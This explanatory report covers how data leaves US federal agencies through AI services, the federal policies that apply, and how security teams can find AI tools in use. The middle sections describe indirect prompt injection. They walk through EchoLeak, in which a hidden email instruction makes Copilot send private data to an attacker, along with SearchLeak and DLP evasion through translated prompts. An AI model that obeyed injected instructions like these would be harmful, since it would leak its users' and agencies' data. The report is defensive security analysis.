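# Securing AI tools in US federal agencies: controlling the data that leaves through AI services

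## Federal networks, AI services and the controls already in place

US federal agencies use AI services to draft letters, summarise files, write software and answer questions from staff. An AI service is a model that people or programs reach over a network, through a web chatbot, an assistant inside office software, or a programming interface that an agency's own software calls. The model usually runs on another organisation's computers, so using it means sending text or files out of the agency. Securing these tools largely means deciding which information may leave and detecting when other information does.

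Long before chatbots arrived, agencies had tightened sign-in, put monitoring software on computers and started collecting logs centrally, mostly to defend against foreign hackers. Security teams that now have to deal with AI services start with these defences and follow rules from several bodies.

### One prompt, there and back

For example, a contracting officer at a civilian agency might paste a page from a bid evaluation into a chatbot and ask for a shorter version. The page starts out on a laptop that the agency owns and configures. Security software on the laptop records that a browser is running and has opened a network connection. If the agency has bought the service, the officer normally signs in through the agency's identity system with the smart card that federal staff carry. If the officer uses a personal account, the sign-in bypasses that system, and the provider holds the record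 of who signed in.

Before the browser can connect, it needs the numerical address that matches the service's name. The laptop looks up the address through a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver, a kind of directory server, which the agency designates. Agencies must also route lookups through infrastructure run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian government networks. The resolvers receive the site's name but none of the prompt.

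The browser then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection. On the way out, the prompt typically crosses a firewall and a web proxy, a relay that checks outgoing requests against the agency's rules. The agency runs these itself or pays a contractor to do so. When someone works from home, their traffic may go through a tunnel to the same proxy or straight to the internet, depending on how the agency set up the laptop. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it briefly holds the full text of the prompt before encrypting it again; otherwise, it has only the destination, the time and the volume of data.

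Federal policy gives only limited support to decrypting network traffic for inspection. Shalanda Young, then acting director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out the government's security strategy in January 2022 in *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022). She warned that an attacker could take over the device that inspects the traffic, and judged this danger higher on the networks staff use for everyday work, where users and destinations are numerous and change often. She thought inspection better suited to applications that guard sensitive data and communicate with a few predictable destinations. Chatbot prompts from office laptops travel over the everyday networks, where agencies have the least encouragement to inspect traffic.

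Telecommunications carriers move the encrypted data from the agency's network to the provider's front-end servers, which decrypt it. The provider's software checks the account, adds any earlier turns of the conversation and the provider's standing instructions, and passes all of it to the model, which may run in a data centre that the provider rents from a cloud company. The model generates the shortened page piece by piece, and the text returns over the same connection and through the same proxy to the officer's browser. A copy of the exchange often stays in the account's history and in the provider's logs for as long as the contract or the terms of service allow. Once the page reaches the provider, the agency's own equipment can no longer protect it, so the agency depends on the settings and promises it has obtained from the provider.

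### What the page may contain

Public information is whatever an agency has released or cleared for release. Pasting it into a chatbot discloses nothing sensitive, except perhaps what the agency is working on.

Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Classified information belongs on systems specifically authorised to hold it, and an ordinary commercial chatbot is not authorised for any of the three levels.

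Controlled unclassified information (CUI) lies between the two. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it, even though it is not classified. President Obama created the category by executive order in 2010, and the National Archives keeps the register of what counts as CUI. The register lists tax and health records, law-enforcement files, details of weak points in critical infrastructure, and "source selection" information, which is what the contracting officer pasted.

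"For official use only" is an older marking that CUI was meant to replace. Agencies applied it by their own rules, alongside dozens of other labels of their own, so the same words could mean different things in different departments. Many old documents still carry the marking, but it does not by itself make them CUI. Someone has to check whether a law or policy covers the contents. A large amount of other material fits none of these classes, such as routine email and draft slides that nobody has marked or released.

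"Unclassified" is a judgement about national security, and unclassified data can still cause harm if it leaks. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen unclassified background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including details of applicants' finances, relatives and foreign contacts. On a smaller scale, a leaked bid evaluation can reveal a company's prices to a rival and force an agency to restart a purchase.

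Unclassified items can also be sensitive in combination, and Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of them if it reveals something damaging that the individual items do not. A chatbot account that holds a year of one office's questions is a compilation too, whether or not it would meet that legal test.

### The controls and their original targets

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on laptops, phones and servers that continuously records what programs do, raises alerts and can isolate a machine. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021) justified buying it by citing malware that changes its own code to avoid recognition, long-running intrusions by skilled groups, and phishing. Traditional security products gave agencies too little visibility to respond to these threats. A browser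 sending a paragraph to a well-known website does not resemble any of the three threats. Some machines, such as mainframes, may have no compatible EDR product.

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools examine the content of what people send or copy, and flag or block what looks sensitive. Typical examples are a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers attached to an email, or a confidential folder being copied to a USB stick. The tools work largely by matching content against number formats, markings, templates or the fingerprints of known files. In the 2022 strategy, Young pushed agencies towards this kind of monitoring and gave chief data officers 120 days to draw up initial categories of sensitive documents, so that software could monitor and perhaps restrict how they were shared. Young expected errors, since a rule that looks for any nine digits in a row will not reliably find Social Security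 numbers, and told agencies to run automated rules in a "report only" mode before letting them interfere with anyone's work.

Log management means collecting the records that systems keep of their activity, protecting them from tampering, and sending them to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and handles incidents. Logs help people notice an intrusion and work out afterwards what it touched, but they don't block anything. The recent federal push followed SolarWinds, an intrusion discovered in late 2020 in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network-management software that many agencies used. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) cited that incident and set detailed logging requirements. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency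 Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) has since replaced them with a more selective scheme.

Zero trust is a design for the whole system, and the other controls are parts of it. The system checks every request for access, and no user, device or program is trusted because of its place on the network. Older designs guarded the edge of the network but checked users less strictly once they were inside, so an intruder with one stolen password could move from system to system. Zero trust aims to stop that movement. The contracting officer presents a different problem, because a real employee on a healthy laptop is entitled to open the bid evaluation, and checks on who may open a file do not control where its contents go next.

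CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model turns the design into something an agency can grade itself against. CISA (2023) released version 2 in April of that year, superseding a first version from September 2021. The model has five pillars, and Young's strategy set a goal under each:

- Identity: staff use accounts that the agency manages, and sign in by methods that resist phishing.
- Devices: the agency has a complete inventory of the devices it operates or authorises, and can detect and respond to incidents on them.
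- Networks: the agency encrypts its DNS lookups and web traffic, and begins to split its network into isolated parts.
- Applications and workloads: the agency treats every application as if it faced the internet, tests it hard and welcomes reports of flaws from outsiders.
- Data: the agency sorts its data into categories, bases protections on them, and monitors access to sensitive data in the cloud.

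Three themes run across all five pillars: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance. CISA wrote the model for federal civilian agencies but also recommends it to other organisations. Version 2 came out less than five months after ChatGPT. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s Zero Trust Maturity Model version 2.0 offers continued modernization efforts*, the model does not address the challenges of broadly incorporating emerging technologies, so a team that wants to fit an AI service into the pillars has to do much of the mapping itself.

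### Who makes the rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency responsible for protecting its own information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. OMB sets policy through numbered memoranda, such as M-22-09, the ninth of fiscal year 2022. CISA helps agencies carry out the policy, runs shared services, and develops the binding directives that the Department of Homeland Security issues to civilian agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the standards and technical guidelines, including the standard reference on zero trust architecture, but does not enforce them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits agencies' performance.

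OMB also issues general FISMA guidance for individual fiscal years. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) appeared that January, but the White House's list of memoranda had no equivalent title for fiscal 2026 as of 9 July 2026. According to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026), OMB had still issued no guidance for fiscal 2026 by September, which left agencies without a clear timeline for completing their inventories of networked devices. Only seven of the 22 civilian agencies GAO reviewed had met all of OMB's inventory requirements.

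Defence and intelligence have separate rules. FISMA treats "national security systems" differently from other federal systems. The category broadly covers systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence work, military command or weapons, but not ordinary payroll systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the National Security Agency set the requirements for these systems. The Department of Defense also has its own zero trust strategy, and for many of its systems it exercises the authority that OMB and CISA would otherwise have. In June 2026 President Trump issued a further directive to national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for agencies to guard advanced models and their data centres against foreign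 adversaries.

OMB's memoranda differ in which agencies and systems they cover. Its EDR memorandum excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Its AI memorandum covers the Department of Defense, but not AI that is part of a national security system. So OMB's AI rules can apply to an office chatbot at the Pentagon even though its EDR rules don't apply to the laptop that connects to it.

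### Three memoranda and their status

The most relevant OMB memoranda are M-22-09 on zero trust, M-22-01 on EDR and M-25-21 on the use of AI. All three appear to be in force in December 2026, although the Trump administration has withdrawn several other Biden-era security memoranda. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the withdrawal of two of those in January 2026.

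No title on the White House's July list suggests a replacement for any of the three. Titles are weak evidence, since the title of January's memorandum didn't mention the two cancellations. The evidence is stronger for zero trust and AI use, because officials were still applying OMB's guidance in 2026. The main evidence that M-22-01 is still in force is the absence of a successor.

Under M-22-09, agencies had 60 days to submit an implementation plan and until the end of fiscal 2024 to meet the goals under the five pillars. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) sets a modest aim, a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity". The deadline passed more than two years ago, and the work continues. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that, as of August 2026, only five of 22 civilian agencies had fully addressed the OMB and NIST guidance GAO selected. Bracken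 (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, identifies the five as the Departments of Transportation, Veterans Affairs and Labor, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

That headline overstates the audit's findings. GAO assessed agencies' plans, so being among the five doesn't prove that an agency's controls work, and the other 17 may have good controls that they documented badly. The details are still discouraging. OMB wants agencies to record how mature zero trust is on their most valuable and highest-impact systems, and Bracken reports that 13 had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. The logging section of M-22-09 is also out of date because it refers agencies to 2021 requirements that OMB has since rescinded.

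Under M-22-01, agencies had 90 days to give CISA access to their existing endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools or to start talks with CISA about getting some, and 120 days to analyse the gaps in their coverage. They must fund and staff the tools, gather data from as many machines as possible, and let CISA use the tools to hunt for intruders. The memo was meant to let CISA see across the whole civilian government and recognise when one attacker was at work in several agencies.

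M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), promotes the adoption of AI at least as much as it restrains it. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and directed each agency to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and to have a policy on acceptable use of generative AI within 270 days, by the end of December 2025. Agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must also list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) applies that requirement and lets an agency report a common use once, even if many offices share it.

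The strictest rules in M-25-21 cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment and assess their impact. They must stop using any that don't meet the minimum practices, unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. A chatbot that shortens memos would rarely count as high-impact, even if the memos were highly sensitive.

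The memorandum is less strict about the data itself. Vought wrote that contracts should bar vendors from using protected federal information to train or improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. Other policies still set the general rules for federal information and systems. Accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorising the information system behind it, so the contracting officer's chatbot could pass the AI review and still lack security approval.

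## Tracing how data leaves through an AI service

Pasting text, as the contracting officer did, is the simplest way for agency information to reach an AI service. An assistant in the word processor could also read the same page, a browser extension could copy it from the screen, or an AI provider could fetch it from the officer's mailbox overnight. These transfers pass through different equipment, so an agency that watches only for pasted text will miss most of them.

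### Mapping the routes

It is easier to start a map from a piece of work, such as evaluating a bid, than from a list of products. The security team asks the people who do the work to walk through it, and notes every tool that touches the information. For each tool, the team then records:

- what the tool can read, which is often much more than the user types
- what starts a transfer: a person's click, a schedule or a step the software chooses
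- which program sends the data, and from which machine
- where the data goes, and under whose account
- which agency sensors lie on that path, and what each one records.

AI agents, in which a model chooses and carries out steps, need a longer entry. In May 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries published joint guidance on them. *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, lists each agent's parts: a model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, a memory and outputs. The map should include all of them because data can come in through the inputs and outside sources, stay in the memory and leave through the tools or outputs.

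The entry for sensors takes the most care. DNS resolvers, EDR and proxies that don't decrypt traffic can all reveal a connection, but they can't show whether it carried a bid evaluation or something harmless. For that, the team needs a tool that reads content, such as a decrypting proxy, DLP software in the browser, or the AI service's own log. It helps to keep "detects the connection" and "records the content" in separate columns.

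Settings vary so much between agencies that the team needs a trial, rather than the product's brochure, to establish what the product records. The team can write a harmless document containing an invented phrase, send it by each route from an ordinary staff laptop, and search the agency's records for the phrase.

### Text and files sent to a public chatbot

Pasting text into an AI service sends that text, which the service usually processes together with the rest of the conversation. Uploading a file sends the whole file, which may include tracked changes, comments, hidden spreadsheet columns and the author's name. In 2025, CISA's acting director uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT.

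The data travels over the browser's encrypted connection, so on the agency's network only a decrypting proxy can read it. EDR does not normally record what someone types into a web page. DLP software on the laptop can catch a paste or an upload if it works with that browser. It is more likely to catch an upload, because the file still carries its markings and a pasted paragraph usually doesn't. If the officer retypes the paragraph on a personal phone, no agency sensor records anything.

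Short block lists don't cover this route well. Anish Patel, director of federal sales at the network company Cloudflare, told the government technology news outlet MeriTalk that staff at a highly regulated organisation were sending data to more than 150 unapproved public AI services. A list of the five or six best-known chatbots would have missed nearly all of them. Cloudflare sells the tools that produced the count, and Patel didn't name the organisation or describe how sensitive the data was.

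### AI features inside approved software

A routine update can add an AI feature to a program that an agency approved years ago. A document reader may get a "summarise" button, or a help-desk system may start drafting replies. The feature sends the open document to a model, often along with other material that the software retrieves to answer the user's request. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs, can search the user's email as well as the open document.

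This traffic uses the software's existing connection. If the agency keeps its files in the vendor's cloud, they may not cross the agency's network, because the vendor's servers pass them directly to the model. The proxy then records ordinary traffic to an approved vendor, and EDR records that Word is running. The request is most likely to appear in the office suite's audit log, provided the agency's licence includes that log and someone has turned it on.

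Information can also reach the wrong people inside the agency. An assistant of this kind typically answers from whatever its user has permission to open, and most organisations have shared some folders too widely. This went unnoticed when people had to know where to look to find a sensitive file, such as one listing salaries. *Detecting AI Security Risks Requires Specialized Tools*, a blog post by the security vendor Tenable, describes employees getting approved chatbots to reveal performance appraisals, financial projections and board slides. The post names no organisations, but the mechanism is plausible. A sensor that watches outgoing traffic can't detect this kind of exposure because the data stays inside the agency.

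### Browser extensions and meeting recorders

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. AI extensions that summarise pages or polish writing commonly request permission to read every site the user visits. An extension with that permission can read pages after the browser has decrypted them, including pages from the agency's internal applications, and send the text to the extension's maker. The user doesn't have to paste anything, so data loss prevention (DLP) rules that monitor the clipboard and file uploads may never run.

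EDR usually attributes the connection to the browser without identifying the extension behind it. The proxy records the address of the extension's maker, which may be an unfamiliar company with no obvious link to AI. A list of installed extensions is more useful than either, and an agency that manages its staff's browsers centrally can usually produce one.

Meeting recorders capture speech, and many also collect shared screens, chat messages and participants' names. Some run on a participant's computer. Others join the call as an extra participant, and the recording goes from the meeting company's cloud to the recorder company's cloud without passing through an agency laptop. The meeting service's attendance record may show the extra participant. If a contractor runs a recorder on their own computer, the agency has no technical record of it and has to rely on the contract and on someone asking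 about recorders at the start of the meeting.

### Desktop and coding agents

Desktop agents carry out tasks on a person's computer, and coding agents write and test software there. Unlike a chatbot, which receives what someone gives it, these agents open files themselves. A coding agent asked to fix a bug may read dozens of files, list folder contents, run commands and send the results to the model, which chooses the next step. Those results can include passwords and access keys that developers have left in configuration files.

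The agent's own program sends most of this to the model provider through a programming interface, over an encrypted connection that browser-based DLP doesn't cover. The commands the agent runs can also connect to other places, such as code libraries or web pages. EDR is the best-placed existing sensor because it can record the agent starting, the commands it launches and the machines they contact. But in EDR records, a coding agent that reads a hundred files and runs a script looks much like a developer doing the same thing.

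Tenable gives the example of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, whose "yolo mode" could automatically run actions on a developer's machine and forward traffic to outside servers. Tenable points out that a cloud access security broker, which sits between users and online services, would not detect this activity because it happens outside the connection between the developer and Cursor. But the post doesn't mention endpoint detection and response (EDR), the existing tool most likely to record a program running commands on a laptop, so the example doesn't show that an agency would have missed the activity.

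### Connectors to mail and file stores

A connector is a standing permission that lets an AI service read or act in another system. To set one up, the officer clicks "connect my mailbox", signs in and approves a list of permissions. The mail system then issues the AI service a token, a digital pass that works without the officer's password. From then on, the service can fetch whatever the permission covers, which may be one folder or ten years of email.

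The data moves from one cloud to another, bypassing the laptop, the DNS resolver and the agency's proxy. These at most record the officer's visit to the approval page, so an EDR dashboard would show nothing wrong. Transfers can continue while the laptop is switched off. The identity system should have a record of the approval, and the audit log of the mail or file store should show the service reading messages, if the agency collects that log in enough detail.

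How much data a connector exposes depends on its permissions. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, CISA, NSA and their partners warned organisations in their joint guidance against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and told them to begin with low-risk tasks.

### Indirect prompt injection and EchoLeak

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider causes the transfer, whereas on the other routes a user or administrator has chosen to use the tool, even if they misjudged what it would send. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, document or web page, and an AI tool that reads the text during an ordinary task follows the instruction.

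This works because a language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one long sequence of text, and processes all of it in the same way. Developers can mark which parts are only data and train the model to give those parts less authority, but these measures reduce the risk without creating a firm boundary. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December 2025. The NCSC post describes such defences as attempts to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not distinguish between them.

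EchoLeak is the best-known example in office software. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private information by sending its user a single email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the sequence:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot. The recipient doesn't need to open it or click on anything.
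2. Later, the recipient asks Copilot about a subject that the email mentions.
3. Copilot searches the mailbox, finds the email and reads it along with the question.
4. Copilot follows the hidden instructions, gathering information from the user's earlier chats and sending it to the attacker's server.

The recipient does nothing careless at any point. Asking an office assistant a work question is what the agency bought it for.

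Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever zero-click AI attack*. Microsoft published a very short advisory on 11 June. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and reproduces Microsoft's one-sentence description of it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

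Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both rated the risk to confidentiality as high, but Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted some ability to alter data and effects beyond the vulnerable component. The difference hardly mattered to an agency's patching team, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft made the repair there, leaving customers with nothing to install.

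CISA's assessment in the same record, from 14 June 2025, lists no exploitation, and Windows Central also reported no evidence of real attacks. EchoLeak is therefore a research demonstration, not a known theft of government data. But customers had few ways to check for themselves, because the email contained ordinary sentences, Copilot searched inside Microsoft's cloud, and the request that carried the data out could resemble normal web traffic. The best evidence would be a log of what Copilot retrieved and what it answered.

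In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Willison (2025) calls the attack an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, read text that an attacker could write, and could send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A mapping team can check each tool for these three features, because a tool that lacks any one of them can't leak data in this way.

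A similar flaw turned up in Copilot a year later. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes a flaw called SearchLeak. Copilot could treat text inside a link as an instruction and then search for data the user was entitled to see. This time the victim had to click the link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious sites might have let it through. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too, and ThaiCERT knew of no attacks that used it.

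| Route | What leaves | Channel | Sensor most likely to help | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Pasted text; whole files with their hidden contents | Browser to provider, encrypted | Proxy for the destination; decrypting proxy or browser DLP for the content | Personal phones; pasted text without markings |
| AI feature in approved software | The open document and anything the assistant retrieves | The software's usual connection, or wholly inside the vendor's cloud | The software's own audit log | Traffic looks like normal use |
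| Browser extension or meeting recorder | Web pages; speech, screens and chat | Browser to the extension's maker; one cloud to another | List of installed extensions; meeting attendance record | Recorders on other people's machines |
| Desktop or coding agent | Local files, command results, stored passwords and keys | The agent's program to the provider, plus any connections its commands open | EDR | Activity resembles a developer's work |
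| Connector | Whatever the permission covers | One cloud to another | Identity system's approval record; mail or file store's audit log | Laptop and network sensors are not on the path |
| Indirect prompt injection | Whatever the tool can read | Any way out that the tool has | The AI service's log of retrieved text and replies | The user does nothing unusual |

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

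EchoLeak did not require the attacker to break into a computer. The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had already broken into one computer when they used the company's own AI tool to reach others.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars) follows the sequence in Binance's own report. In June, an employee on the team that develops the exchange's wallets, the software that holds and trades its currency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job downloaded malicious code as part of interviews with a fictitious company.

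*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the engineer's endpoint security tools failed to detect this malware. On 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the machines of two colleagues. One of those machines held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to launch the theft from the other machine, and emptied the first wallets within minutes. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

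Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. Neither account explains how the tool helped the attackers, and neither mentions prompt injection. The attackers might have tricked a model, or they might have used the tool's access to other machines as they would have used any administrator's program. The case is good evidence that an internal AI tool can become a path between computers, but much weaker evidence about vulnerabilities in models.

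Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, drew a similar distinction in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal said the new element was that the victim had AI. The rest was classic technique, and "none of it required a model," according to Segal: a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

The hackers reached the AI tool in October through the computer of the engineer they had deceived with a fake job, but some coverage put more of the blame on AI. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the June victim was trying to install a popular AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. That download gave the hackers useful knowledge,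 but someone installing software unrelated to AI could have clicked on the same kind of advertisement.

### Is this a new attack surface?

An attack surface is all the points where an attacker could get into a system or take data out. Tenable calls the one that AI tools create "entirely new". Cloudflare's Patel told MeriTalk that AI is making the attack surface easier to attack more than it is changing it, and that shadow AI is "not fundamentally different from shadow IT", the older habit of using unapproved software at work. Both views need to be judged on their arguments, because both companies sell products for securing AI. Tenable's post promotes one, and Patel's interview covers Cloudflare's AI Security Suite.

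Security tools are good at stopping traffic to bad addresses, but an AI service may be one that the agency has approved and wants people to use. Practitioners who think the surface is new point to this first, although approved email and cloud storage have had the same problem for decades, since an employee can send the wrong attachment through either. AI now gives staff a good reason to send whole working documents to one outside address all day, so a security team can learn less from that address than from the recipient of an email.

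They also point to the content of prompts, which is free text, so a paragraph copied into a prompt loses the label on its original file. An assistant can also turn a marked document into ten unmarked summaries in a minute, each worded differently, and software that matches fingerprints of known files will struggle to recognise any of them. Tenable notes that a user can get past a DLP filter by writing a prompt in another language or in Morse code, though this also works in email and so isn't specific to AI.

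Agencies buy DLP to control outgoing data, though it may do this badly when the data is a paragraph in a chat window. Some vendors go further and write as though agencies had no defences against outgoing leaks at all. GovLoop's *Out From the Shadows*, which introduces a video interview with the founder of the security company BlackFog, says that traditional defences "are not designed to monitor or control data that leaves an agency".

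Patel's side has the better case on public chatbots. Pasting a bid evaluation into a chatbot is much like pasting it into a free translation site or a personal email account, and often no attacker is involved. The consequences can be worse if the provider keeps the text or trains on it, but this kind of leak is familiar. Patel is also right about browser extensions and meeting recorders. Extensions that read too much and people who recorded meetings without asking existed long before chatbots. An agency can deal with both tools largely as unapproved software.

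AI features in approved software are harder to classify. When an assistant reveals a salary file to the wrong employee, the sceptics are right that the fault lies in the file's permissions and predates the assistant. But a search tool that can answer plain-language questions makes an old permissions mistake much easier to exploit. Tenable is also right that approving the tool doesn't remove the risk, and that sensors built to watch traffic between users and online services may miss it.

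Connectors are also partly familiar and partly new. Applications have long requested standing access to mailboxes, and attackers have long tricked people into granting it, so the permission and its record in the identity system are not new. The new part is a model inside the application that reads the mailbox and can act on what it finds. Anyone who knows the officer's email address can then send text to a program that has the officer's access rights.

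Indirect prompt injection has the strongest claim to being new, even though mixing instructions with data is one of the oldest faults in computing. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can dependably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. The NCSC prefers to compare them to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting for them. Engineers can fix the classic version of that fault, but the NCSC calls a model "inherently confusable". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes its warning that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", which is a reason for buyers to be wary of any vendor that promises to eliminate it.

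Desktop and coding agents pose both an old problem and a new one. Installing one without approval is shadow IT, which EDR can detect. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection because they read web pages and files that outsiders may have written, and they can do more damage than a chatbot because they can run commands with the developer's rights. CISA (2026) states that the autonomy and interconnectedness of agents "introduce new cybersecurity risks". Even Patel, who plays down the novelty elsewhere, considers the risk "exponentially greater" when systems act for a person with no human in the loop. Approving a coding agent addresses only the shadow IT problem. The agency also has to decide which files the agent may read, which commands it may run and which outside addresses it may contact.

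## Finding the AI tools in use and deciding which to allow

An agency can't set limits for a coding agent it doesn't know about, so the security team has to search for the tools in use before deciding which to allow. Most of the evidence is already in records the agency keeps for other reasons. Searching three months of records is sensible because some people open a tool only when a quarterly report is due.

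### Searching the agency's records

Domain-name (DNS) and proxy records are the quickest to search for the addresses of known AI services. DNS records normally identify the machine that looked up an address, and proxy records usually add the user, the time and the amount of data sent. Sorting by the amount of data helps the team decide whom to call first. Someone who sent 40 megabytes to a chatbot in one afternoon has probably uploaded files, so the team should call that person before a colleague who made two hundred short visits. Lists of AI addresses go out of date quickly, so the team should also check unfamiliar sites that have recently started to receive a lot of data.

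These records produce false alarms because many ordinary websites load a chatbot whether or not the visitor uses it. They also miss personal phones, connectors and AI features inside approved software.

An agency account and a personal account on the same service often share a web address. Netskope's *The Federal AI Security Playbook*, a guide from a network security vendor, describes traditional tools as poor at telling the two apart. An agency can make a rough check at no cost by comparing traffic with sign-in records. If 400 people sent data to a service last month and the agency's identity system recorded 250 of them signing in, up to 150 may have used personal accounts.

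The identity system also lists the connectors that staff have approved and the permissions each one received. This list is the best place to find meeting recorders and email assistants that leave no trace on a laptop. The team should sort it by permission and review any connector that can read a whole mailbox, since a small company's name may not reveal that its product uses AI. The list omits accounts that people opened with an email address and password. The team can look for those by searching the mail system for "confirm your address" messages, which most services send to anyone who registers with a work email.

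Software and browser-extension inventories find desktop agents, coding tools and extensions. They can also find models that staff run on their own machines, which Netskope lists among the things people set up without oversight. Once downloaded, a local model may generate no outside traffic, and it is a smaller leak risk unless someone connects it to outside tools. Inventories often miss programs that run without installation and add-ons inside a developer's code editor. They also miss AI features added in an update, because the product's name stays the same. To find those, someone has to read the release notes or ask the vendor. An inventory also covers only the machines the agency knows it has.

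Purchase-card records show who paid for a subscription. *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, a post by the research and advisory firm Forrester, explains why these purchases escape review. A subscription at $20 or $30 a month falls far below the threshold for procurement review, which is about $5,000 in some state governments. The federal limit for simplified "micro-purchases" is higher, at $15,000 for most goods since October 2025, so the same gap exists in federal agencies. Card records miss free accounts and subscriptions that staff pay for themselves, and they may show only the store's name for a purchase made through an app store.

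Of these methods, only staff surveys can cover personal phones and find out why people chose a tool. People answer more usefully when the team asks what they used last month to summarise, translate, transcribe or write code, and promises not to punish honest answers. Asking whether they have used unapproved AI invites a denial. Asking about tasks also picks up tools that people don't think of as AI, such as grammar checkers. Developers are worth interviewing separately. *Federal Leaders Confront the Next Wave of AI Security Risks*, from GovCIO Media & Research, reports that speakers at an event run by the security vendor Zscaler named developers among the heaviest users of AI and suggested giving them a say in writing the rules.

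If staff mention a tool that appears in none of the other records, those records have a gap, and it is worth finding out which one should have included the tool.

### Comparing the results with the AI inventory

M-25-21 requires most agencies to keep an inventory of their AI use cases, so the security team has an official list to check its findings against. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* tells agencies to include AI embedded in other systems and to list a use when in doubt. The team can match its own records to the entries' fields for the vendor, personal information and an authorisation to operate (ATO), an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system.

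The team's findings are hard to match to the inventory because the team has found tools and the inventory lists uses. OMB allows agencies to report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports, transcribing meetings and generating code, so a single line for "first drafts" may stand for a dozen products. Staff are also most likely to paste something sensitive during these everyday uses. Netskope tells agencies that their inventory is also their "attack surface map", which is good advice only if the team adds the missing detail. The team needs its own register with a row for each tool, linked to the inventory's use-case number where there is one.

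| Result of the comparison | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Tool found, with its own inventory entry | Known use | Check that the ATO covers the AI feature and the data people send |
| Tool found, but only a common use reported | OMB allows collective reporting | Add the tool to the register and find an owner |
| Tool found, no entry | Shadow AI, exempt research, or a tool that arrived after the inventory | Ask users what they do with it, and tell the Chief AI Officer |
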